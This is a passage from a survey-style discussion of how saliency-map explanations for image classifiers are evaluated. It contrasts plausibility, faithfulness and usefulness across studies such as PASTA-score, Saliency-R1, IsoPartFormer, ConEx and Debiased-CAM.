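Ratings might fail to predict usefulness because people rate something else. Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, examined what ratings correlate with. For each photograph, ten people circled the areas that best explained the object. Their combined outlines formed a graded mask, brightest where most people agreed, often on an animal's face. Another 200 people then rated, from 1 to 10, how well Grad-CAM maps explained photographs of cats and dogs.

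The ratings had a correlation of 0.43 with how closely a map matched the graded mask, and 0.27 with how closely it matched a plain outline of the animal. Squaring these figures shows that the two comparisons account for about 18% and 7% of the variation in ratings, respectively, so even agreement with other people's choices explains only a small part of the variation.

Raters' leniency explains some of the rest. No participant rated any map below 3, although several maps scored below 0.3 out of 1 against both standards. Most of those maps marked only one animal in a photograph of several. Raters also objected more to maps that missed part of the animal than to maps that spilled into the background, a preference Zhao and colleagues also found with outlined objects. They rated LIME's blocky patches lower than Grad-CAM's smooth heat maps, and this difference did not match the maps' scores against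 the masks.

Mohseni and colleagues assume the maps are faithful and do not test whether they are. A high score on their benchmark means a map marks what people would have marked, so the study compares two ways of measuring plausibility.

Two such measures can agree much more closely than this. Schneider (2026), in *On the Explainability of Vision–Language Models in Art History*, compared seven methods for making saliency maps for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Schneider tested how often the maps located labelled figures and objects in nearly 2,000 artworks. Then 33 participants marked items such as the snake in Franz von Stuck's *Adam and Eve* and ranked the seven maps by how well they matched the marked area.

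The two rankings were broadly the same. CLIP Surgery and LeGrad, two methods designed for models of this kind, came near the top of both, and Grad-CAM and two related methods came at the bottom. On one of the collections, CLIP Surgery located 52.3% of the labelled items under the looser of two standards, compared with 26.8% for Grad-CAM. The agreement is unsurprising because maps score higher on both tests when they mark what people have marked.

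How closely participants' rankings agreed also depended on the concept. Agreement was strong for the snake (0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement) and the flowers in a Monet (0.83), but weak for "lustful", which has no obvious location. In Botticelli's *Lamentation*, participants often wrongly marked other mourners as the Virgin Mary, so they might have ranked a map that highlighted only her below one with the same error. Schneider warns that a map's legibility can be deceptive and does not make the model transparent.

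### A program that predicts ratings

Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, had 24 people answer six questions about explanations from 20 methods, producing about 633,000 ratings. One question was whether the explanation matched how the rater would have explained the class. The researchers then trained a program called PASTA-score to predict the answers for new explanations, with the aim of replacing human raters.

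To rate a saliency map, the program receives the class name and the photograph with the map laid over it. A large pretrained model turns the picture into a list of numbers, and a small network turns those numbers into a rating. On the question of whether the map matches the rater's own explanation, the best version's predictions had a correlation of about 0.50 with the most common human answer. A single rater's answers had a correlation of 0.84, but that figure is somewhat inflated because the rater's own answers were counted in finding the most common one.

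The program has no access to the classifier's calculations, so it can't distinguish the two toy classifiers any better than a viewer can. Even if it imitated human taste perfectly, it could still give no information about which classifier the map describes.

PASTA-score predicted a rating of 1.85 for guided backpropagation, well below the 3.15 it predicted for Grad-CAM. In the experiment by Kares and colleagues, however, guided backpropagation beat Grad-CAM on most of the mathematical measures, and participants reported equal satisfaction with the two. The difference in satisfaction may arise because each participant saw only one kind of map, whereas the people whose ratings PASTA-score is based on saw many.

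Kazmierczak and colleagues also used the program to pick the most likeable map for each photograph from a range of methods. The chosen maps had an average faithfulness score of 0.0627, compared with 0.0579 across all the methods. The researchers conclude that maps can become more appealing without becoming less faithful. But their faithfulness score is a correlation, and both averages are close to zero, so by this measure the maps were not very faithful to begin with.

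In another experiment, they changed how RISE weights its random masks:

$$w=\lambda\,S_{\text{liking}}+(1-\lambda)\,S_{\text{class}}$$

$S_{\text{liking}}$ is the predicted rating and $S_{\text{class}}$ is the classifier's score. With $\lambda=0$ the method is ordinary RISE. Giving liking some weight made the maps slightly tidier, but with $\lambda=1$, where only liking counted, the maps began to mark spurious areas and leave out real ones. The researchers had expected such maps to be of little use, since the classifier's score no longer affects the weights.

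### More helpful, but no better for accuracy

People can also rate an explanation as helpful when it does not help them. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, tested this with text. Participants read a question, a passage and an answer, and judged whether the answer was right. Each saw eight answers, half of them wrong. Some saw highlights from integrated gradients or from a version of LRP, both applied to the language model BERT. Others saw highlights people made earlier to explain their own answers. The researchers told everyone that the answers and highlights came from an AI.

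| What participants saw | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| No highlights | 79.2% |
| Integrated gradients | 80.8% |
| LRP | 72.5% |
| Human highlights | 71.9% |
| Only the answer highlighted | 71.7% |

Participants rated the human highlights significantly more helpful than either machine version, and 1.2 points higher than integrated gradients on a five-point scale. But they rated the human highlights no more helpful than just marking the answer in the passage. Integrated gradients had the lowest ratings and the highest accuracy, although none of the differences in accuracy was significant with only about 15 people per group.

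Pafla and colleagues suggest that people compare the highlights with the words they would have chosen and are pleased when the two match. The researchers noticed themselves doing the same while preparing the study. Unconvincing highlights may have made participants check the passage more carefully, which would fit with their taking longer when shown integrated gradients. The study did not test this directly, and participants who saw no highlights did almost as well.

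Among participants who saw any kind of explanation, including written ones, those who trusted the AI more tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.38). So did those who were more satisfied with the explanations (−0.25) or found them more helpful (−0.26). These correlations compare different people, so they don't show that better-liked explanations reduce accuracy. They also depend on how often the AI was wrong, because distrust helps more when half of its answers are wrong.

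### When ratings and performance agree

In one set of experiments, ratings followed performance closely. In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues blacked out all but the most important 5% of each of 60 photographs. They chose that 5% in four ways. For two of them, they tracked people's gaze as they viewed the photograph, or asked people to draw around the part they thought mattered. For the other two, they used maps of a ResNet-152 network made with Grad-CAM or with XRAI, which adds up integrated gradients over connected regions.

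In the harder of two versions of the task, 24 people saw a label such as "lighthouse" and decided whether the visible fragment matched it. Afterwards, 32 people who had done either version rated from 1 to 10 how well each fragment depicted its category. The researchers also gave the fragments to the network and recorded how often the right class was among its top five predictions.

| How the 5% was chosen | Objects: rating | Objects: human errors | Objects: network's top five | Indoor scenes: rating | Indoor scenes: human errors |
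|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | 9.4 | 4.0% | 35% | 7.0 | 6.2% |
| Drawing | 9.7 | 4.2% | 80% | 6.8 | 9.0% |
| Grad-CAM | 6.7 | 15.0% | 30% | 7.2 | 6.0% |
| XRAI | 8.6 | 7.5% | 50% | 4.5 | 16.2% |

Grad-CAM often showed the base of a lighthouse or windmill and missed the top, so people made more mistakes with it than with XRAI and rated it lower. For indoor scenes, people made fewer mistakes with Grad-CAM and rated it higher. It often included the dishes on a dining table, while XRAI tended to pick out a chair seat or a dark computer screen.

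The ratings worked well here because people could see what they were rating. People can tell whether a fragment looks like a lighthouse, especially after trying to recognise it, and they weren't asked what the network had used. Müller and colleagues also point out that their study can't show whether maps are useful, since people would do better with the whole photograph.

For objects, both people and the network did better with fragments from XRAI than from Grad-CAM. People did equally well with fragments based on human gaze and on drawings, but the network did far better with drawings. It even did better with drawings than with fragments from its own maps. Of the 20 photographs of objects, it succeeded on 16 with drawings, 10 with XRAI and 6 with Grad-CAM.

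The people who made the drawings knew nothing about the network, so these results don't show that the drawings were the most faithful explanations. A network can name the class from a fragment even if it relied on something else in the full photograph. The black surroundings are also unusual input for a network, and the scattered blobs of the gaze fragments may have disrupted its classification more than the connected drawings did. For indoor scenes, the network recognised nothing from 5% of the picture. Once about a quarter was visible, it did best with XRAI, the method people had found hardest for those scenes.

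### Why the rankings come apart

One possible reason for a weak correlation is that the measures are poor. Random error in either measure pulls a correlation towards zero:

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{q_1q_2}$$

Here $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the reliabilities of the two measures, meaning the share of the variation in each that reflects real differences. Suppose the true correlation between faithfulness and usefulness is 0.8, and the reliabilities are 0.5 and 0.3. The expected correlation in an experiment is then about 0.31, which would almost never be detectable with six methods.

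On average, random error only weakens a relationship, but a consistent bias can reverse it. Deletion tends to favour sharp maps, so if people find broad patches easier to use, maps with good deletion scores could be less useful to them. The high scores for guided backpropagation show that the measures do have such biases. The weak results are therefore little evidence about whether truly faithful maps are more useful.

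Poor judgement also explains part of the gap between how much people like a map and how much it helps them. Raters are lenient, respond to a map's style and favour maps that fit what they already believe. But the Dresden participants rated fragments accurately when they could see everything they needed. People seem to judge legibility and plausibility reasonably well, and their ratings mislead mainly when researchers treat them as evidence of faithfulness.

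Even with perfect measures and careful judges, rankings of maps by plausibility, faithfulness and usefulness would still sometimes disagree, because these are different qualities. For the toy classifier that relies mostly on grass, map A is more plausible, map B is more faithful, and which is more useful depends on the task.

A saliency map may also need to be faithful to be useful, even if greater faithfulness doesn't make it more useful. For example, a map that roughly highlights the snow is enough to show a person that a classifier relies on snow, and a more precise map may not help them further.

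The results from Colin and colleagues fit this account better than their conclusion about faithfulness might suggest. The control map, which ignored the classifier, gave no clear benefit in any task, while six maps calculated from the classifier raised people's success on the wolves and huskies by 6% to 34%. So it probably mattered that the map came from the classifier when people had to learn what the classifier was doing, even though deletion scores could not show which of the six would help most.

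## Can maps be made both convincing and faithful?

A developer who wants customers to see a convincing map can retrain the model or change how the map is drawn. The toy classifier gets 0.7 of its "dog" score from the grass, so map B, which marks the grass, is faithful but unconvincing. Retraining could swap the weights for dog and grass, which would make map A, which marks the dog, both convincing and faithful. The developer could instead leave the classifier alone and have the drawing program always mark the animal, but the map would then be convincing without being faithful.

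| | Score, dog on a lawn | Score, dog on a beach | Brightest part of the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 1.0 | 0.3 | Grass |
| Retrained classifier | 1.0 | 0.8 | Dog |
| Original classifier, redrawn map | 1.0 | 0.3 | Dog |

Someone who sees only the lawn photograph can't tell the last two rows apart. Retraining makes the classifier use what people expect it to use, while redrawing the map hides the mismatch. Redrawing can be harmless, for example when it only improves the colours or adds a caption.

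### Training for cleaner maps

Adversarial training makes a classifier harder to fool. For every training photograph, a program searches for the tiny change to the pixels that most increases the classifier's error, and the classifier then learns from the changed photograph:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{|\delta_i|\le\epsilon}L(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the photograph, $y$ its label, $\delta$ the change, $\epsilon$ the largest change allowed at any pixel, $L$ the error and $\theta$ the classifier's weights. This training also tends to produce sparser gradient maps, with most of the credit on fewer pixels.

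Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, explain why training should affect a map's stability. For a one-layer model $f(x)=H(w\cdot x)$, the gradient map is $M(x)=H'(w\cdot x)\,w$, and the maps for two similar photographs $x$ and $x'$ satisfy

$$\lVert M(x')-M(x)\rVert\le \max|H''|\;\lVert w\rVert^2\;\lVert x'-x\rVert$$

$H''$ measures how sharply the function bends. The less it bends, the less the map can change between similar photographs. The proof covers only one layer, but it led Bhusal and colleagues to try improving deeper networks with a smoothing step. This step blurs the feature maps after the first block of layers, mixes them and adds the result to the unblurred ones. They compared ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with smoothing.

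| | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy, ImageNette | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| Sparseness of gradient maps, CIFAR-10 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| ROAD result of gradient maps, CIFAR-10 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| ROAD result of gradient maps, ImageNette | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| "Sufficient information" (1–5) | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
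| "I trust the model's classification" (1–5) | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |

ImageNette is a set of ten easy classes from ImageNet. Higher numbers are better in every row, including ROAD, which removes pixels and measures how much this harms the classifier's predictions.

Adversarial training made the maps more stable when the researchers added noise to the photographs, but also more likely to change when the classifier's scores hardly changed. Smoothing reduced this problem without removing it. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the instability score for gradient maps from 2.33 to 2.55, and smoothing lowered it only to 2.54.

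The ratings come from 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. Each student rated all three networks' gradient maps for 20 pictures, without knowing which network had produced which map. In a side-by-side comparison, 58% found the smoothed network's map easiest to understand, 27% chose the adversarial network's and 15% the ordinary network's. Students called the ordinary maps "too noisy" and praised the smoothed ones for matching the object.

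The study measured whether the maps seemed sufficient and trustworthy to the students, but not whether the students could recognise an unfaithful map or predict a network's answers. Their trust was also higher for a network that makes about twice as many mistakes on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures (19.2% versus 9.1%), although that network resists deliberate attacks far better.

The ROAD results are better evidence of faithfulness, and most of them improved, though integrated gradients on pictures of clothing fell from 0.32 to 0.28. But the maps being compared come from different networks, so some of the difference may come from how each network reacts to missing pixels. ROAD also gives blurry maps better scores, so smoothing could improve the results without making the maps more faithful.

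Adversarial training may still bring a network closer to what people expect. Bhusal and colleagues cite earlier work in which adversarially trained networks relied more on shape. But the training doesn't guarantee this for the toy classifier, because it only teaches the classifier to ignore tiny changes to the pixels, and removing a lawn takes a larger change.

### Robust networks and faithful maps

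In 2023, Nielsen and colleagues investigated whether robust networks, whose maps often look more plausible, also produce more faithful maps. They compared an ordinary network with two robust ones. One was trained on pictures with added random noise. The other was a Bayesian network, which represents each weight as a range of likely values instead of a single number. The pictures came from CIFAR-10 and three medical collections, of colon tissue, skin and blood cells.

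Across six map methods, neither robust network had consistently more faithful maps. With the plain gradient, however, the Bayesian network's maps were more faithful than those of the other two networks. That result depends on Nielsen and colleagues' own test, which favours gradients, but they compared each result with the effect of adding random noise to the same network's pictures, which makes the networks easier to compare.

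The study shows that a network can become more robust without its maps reliably becoming more faithful. This doesn't contradict the ROAD results above, because neither robust network had been adversarially trained.

### Rewarding maps that match people's boxes

*Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) builds people's expectations into the training of Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model that takes a picture and a question and writes an answer. Its saliency map adds up how much each patch of the picture contributes directly to the scores of the words in the answer. The map follows these contributions through the model's written reasoning, and counts only information that reaches the answer that way.

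For 8,080 questions, the training data included a box around the part of the picture needed for the answer. The model wrote eight responses to each question, and training made the responses with above-average rewards more likely. The reward was

$$R=R_{\text{correct answer}}+R_{\text{format}}+\frac{\text{credit inside the box}}{\text{credit in the whole picture}}$$

On test questions, the average share of credit inside the box rose from 19.3% for the original model to 30.1% after training with a reward for the map. The same training without that reward raised the share to 25.3%, so less than half of the gain came from the map reward. That reward also raised average accuracy on nine benchmarks by about 1.5 points.

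Overlap with the box measures plausibility, as agreement with a radiologist's outline does, though Gong and colleagues treat it as a sign of faithfulness. They also added random noise either inside or outside the box and measured how much accuracy fell. This test is more informative because it doesn't use the map.

| Fall in accuracy, in points | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Weak noise inside the box | 10.0 | 16.4 |
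| Weak noise outside the box | 6.9 | 8.0 |
| Strong noise inside the box | 20.3 | 25.5 |
| Strong noise outside the box | 15.4 | 15.4 |

(The paper's column headings would mean that accuracy rose as the noise got stronger. The figures here assume that the two middle headings are the wrong way round.)

Noise inside the box hurt the trained model more than the original, which suggests that training made it depend more on the marked area. Noise outside the box lowered the trained model's accuracy by at least as much as the original's. The paper states that this noise hurt the trained model less, but that model stayed more accurate only because it started higher, at 74.4% instead of 70.8%. In the toy classifier's terms, training seems to have increased the weight of the dog without reducing that of the grass. The test compares the trained model only with the original, so it can't show how much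 of the change came from the map reward.

Gong and colleagues tested the map method itself with deletion and insertion, where it did as well as or better than most of its rivals, but they used a smaller model that had not had this training. Rewarding the map could weaken its connection with the answer. The map counts only direct contributions, so a model could earn the reward by moving those into the box while information from the background still reached the answer indirectly. The noise test suggests that the training did more than this.

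Twelve volunteers rated the maps for ten questions, and their average rating rose from 3.6 to 4.5 out of 5. The researchers had told them that a good map should be relevant to the question, so a plausible map would score well.

### Explaining only what each part contributes

Some classifiers have an explanation built in. A bird classifier of this kind compares regions of the image with typical examples of each species and reports how much evidence each region supplied. But in a transformer, attention passes information between image patches. By the last layers, the representation of a patch on the wing may also contain information about the head or the branch behind it.

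In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) measured how much these classifiers depend on such leakage by running each region through the network with all the other patches removed. The table shows some of their results on photographs of 200 bird species.

| Accuracy | With leakage | Regions isolated | Isolated and retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoViT | 82.5% | 0.7% | 15.4% |
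| ProtoPNet | 82.9% | 42.6% | 54.3% |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8% | 55.9% | 85.1% |

When the researchers treated the whole photograph as one region, accuracy stayed almost the same, so the loss came from separating the regions. ProtoViT's accuracy dropped sharply partly because its regions are very small. After retraining with larger regions, it reached 44.8%, still far below its original accuracy.

Another classifier in the comparison, built on a larger network and tested on 300 photographs, resembles the toy example. It recognised 90.0% of the birds from the patches it had assigned to the background, but only 9.3% from those it had assigned to the bird. Its explanation nevertheless presented the bird as the basis for the classification. Because the classifier itself assigned the patches, some "background" patches may have contained parts of the bird.

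Tomczyk and colleagues then built IsoPartFormer, a classifier that cannot leak in this way. It finds up to six parts of an object without human labels and processes each one alone. Some evidence depends on two parts together, so it also processes each pair. The score for class $c$ is a sum:

$$\text{score}_c=\sum_k z_c^{(k)}+\sum_{u<v}z_c^{(uv)}$$

Each $z_c^{(k)}$ measures how similar part $k$ is to a typical example for the class, and each $z_c^{(uv)}$ does the same for a pair of parts. The explanation shows these numbers for the chosen class alongside those for the next three candidates. IsoPartFormer was right 91.9% of the time on the birds, compared with 92.6% for a version that let information pass freely between parts.

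To check the explanations, the researchers removed each part from 200 photographs and compared the effect with the contribution stated in the explanation. The rank correlation was 0.94, compared with at most 0.34 for the six other classifiers. Another table in the paper gives 0.90 for the full model. The design makes a high correlation likely, because removing a part removes only that part's terms. In another test, the researchers replaced one part with the same part from a different class. The evidence from that part then usually supported the new class, and the evidence from the other parts barely changed.

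These explanations are faithful about where the evidence comes from, but they don't show whether a wing mattered for its colour or its pattern. IsoPartFormer also meets people's expectations by excluding most of the background before it classifies the image. If the program that finds the object mistakenly includes the flower a hummingbird is drinking from, the classifier could rely on the flower.

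The improvement for people was much smaller than the improvement in faithfulness. In a pilot study, 33 participants used explanations to pick a bird's true class from four candidates and to predict the model's answer.

| | Picked the true class | Predicted the model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 40.4% | 38.4% |
| ProtoViT | 39.4% | 46.5% |
| PDiscoFormer | 25.3% | 33.3% |
| IsoPartFormer | 43.4% | 51.5% |

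The researchers report only the difference from PDiscoFormer as significant. The percentages would fit 99 answers per method, or three from each participant. If so, participants picked the true class three more times with IsoPartFormer than with Grad-CAM. The study is too small to show whether people benefit from the greater faithfulness.

### Putting names on a map

*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) leaves the classifier unchanged and adds named concepts, such as "yellow beak", to its maps. The names address Müller's point that a map shows only where the evidence is.

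A language model first suggests features for each class, and a segmentation program looks for them in photographs. ConEx keeps features that appear in at least 15% of the class's photographs and pass a test of how well the marked areas cover the object. For each one, it averages the network's activity for examples of the feature and subtracts the average for other features. The result works like the "more striped" direction in TCAV. ConEx uses it to locate the feature in a new photograph, then multiplies this location map by an LRP map, so that an area is bright only if both maps mark it. Finally, it weights each feature by how much the class probability $p_c$ falls when that feature is blanked out:

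$$w_k=\frac{p_c(x)-p_c(x\text{ without }k)}{p_c(x)}$$

ConEx beat eight other map methods on deletion and insertion. It also had the best overall results on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds whose parts researchers can remove to check directly how much each one matters.

The choice of concepts can still hide a bad cue. Suppose ConEx has "dog" and "collar tag" on its list but not "grass". If we treat the toy score as a probability, blanking the dog gives a weight of 0.2 and blanking the tag gives 0.1. If the software rescales the map to full brightness, the dog is brightest, the tag is half as bright and the grass is dark. Each weight is correct, but together they account for only 0.3 of a score of 1.0. Printing that total beside the map would show viewers that something is missing.

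Elisha and colleagues suggest that concepts that match human ideas may reduce the influence of spurious correlations on the explanation. But if the classifier relies on those correlations, leaving them out makes the explanation more convincing and less faithful.

In the user study, 58 people saw a photograph with one concept highlighted and had to find the matching concept among five. They were right 72.1% of the time with ConEx, compared with 58.5% and 34.3% for two other concept methods and 20% for guessing. The task tested whether people could recognise what the map marked, so the result is good evidence that the maps are legible, but not that they are faithful.

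### Copying the map of a sharp photograph

When a photograph is blurry, a classifier's map often drifts away from the object. Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim (2022), in *Debiased-CAM to mitigate systematic error with faithful visual explanations of machine learning*, trained a network to correct this. One network classifies the sharp photograph and produces a Grad-CAM map. A second network receives the blurry version and learns both to name the class and to reproduce the first network's map:

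$$L=L_{\text{class}}+\omega\,L_{\text{map}}$$

$L_{\text{map}}$ is the average squared difference between the two maps, and $\omega$ is its weight. The second network also classified blurry photographs better than a network trained on them without map matching. This suggests that matching the map helped the second network use better evidence, as successful retraining should.

Zhang and colleagues call a map faithful if it resembles the map of the sharp photograph, but that resemblance does not show what the second network used to classify the image. They acknowledge that the uncorrected maps, although misleading to users, accurately reflected how the ordinary network worked. The 32 raters nevertheless rated these maps least truthful, and gave the corrected maps an average of 7.21 out of 10 with weak blur and 6.00 with strong blur.

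Another 155 people used the maps to identify objects in blurry photographs. With weak blur, corrected maps reduced their errors from 18.2% to 9.5%. With strong blur, people got about a fifth of the answers wrong whichever maps they saw, but they still rated the corrected maps more helpful than the uncorrected ones (0.60 against −0.49, on a scale from −3 to 3). One participant said that a misleading map "helps make a blurry picture more clear", then saw the sharp photograph and realised that the map had marked the wrong place.

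The reduction in errors with weak blur is a real benefit, but it doesn't show that the corrected maps were faithful, because maps that ignored the classifier have helped people in the same way. Zhang and colleagues warn that convincing but unfaithful explanations could be used more seriously, by a company that retrains the explanations of an unfair model to make the model appear fair.

### What approval does to a map

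A plausible map can be reasonable evidence about the classifier before anyone optimises maps for approval. In the example of the radiologists' outlines, a match multiplied the odds by 8 that the classifier relied on the expected area. Suppose developers then adjust the method until people like its maps, and it marks the expected area 95% of the time when the classifier relies on that area and 90% of the time when it doesn't. More maps look right, but a match now multiplies the odds by only about 1.06, so it provides almost no evidence about what the classifier relies on.

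This can happen without any intention to deceive. Developers who try several map methods and keep the one with the best-looking results are also optimising for approval. A program that predicts human ratings, such as PASTA-score, speeds up this selection.

Retraining can avoid the problem if it really makes the classifier rely on the animal. The viewer's belief is then correct, but the evidence for it has to come from outside the map. If the training rewarded overlap with the boxes people drew, greater overlap mainly shows that the training worked as intended.

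### Showing that both have improved

The simplest check on a retrained classifier is to change the photograph without consulting the map. If retraining raises the score for a dog on a beach from 0.3 to 0.8, the classifier now depends more on the dog. The comparison should include a classifier that had the same extra training but no reward for the map. It also helps to draw maps with a method that wasn't used in training, such as occlusion, because a model can learn to satisfy the formula for one kind of map without changing much else. If only the map was redrawn, researchers can keep the classifier fixed and remove parts of the photograph, filling the gaps in several ways, to test whether the new map predicts the effect better than the old one.

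Most ordinary photographs work poorly for these tests, because a method that always marks the expected object will often do well on both plausibility and faithfulness. Researchers need cases where the two disagree, and they can create them by planting a cue, such as the red square on every training photograph of a dog. They would confirm that the classifier relies on the square and then apply the new method.

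| | Map marks the square | Map leaves the square dark |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier still relies on the square | Faithful but less plausible | Plausible but unfaithful |
| Classifier no longer relies on the square | Neither plausible nor faithful | Plausible and faithful |

Adding the square to a photograph of an empty lawn shows which row of the table applies. If the classifier outputs "dog", a map that leaves the square dark has become more convincing by hiding the cause of that output. A retraining method succeeds if it moves the classifier to the bottom right. A redrawing method can't change the row, so one that is faithful on this test must produce a map that people may like less.

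The same photographs could test whether people benefit from the maps. After studying the maps, participants would predict the classifier's answers for dogs without the square and for lawns with it. Their own expectations would lead them to the wrong answers, so they would succeed only if they had learned something true about the classifier from the maps.
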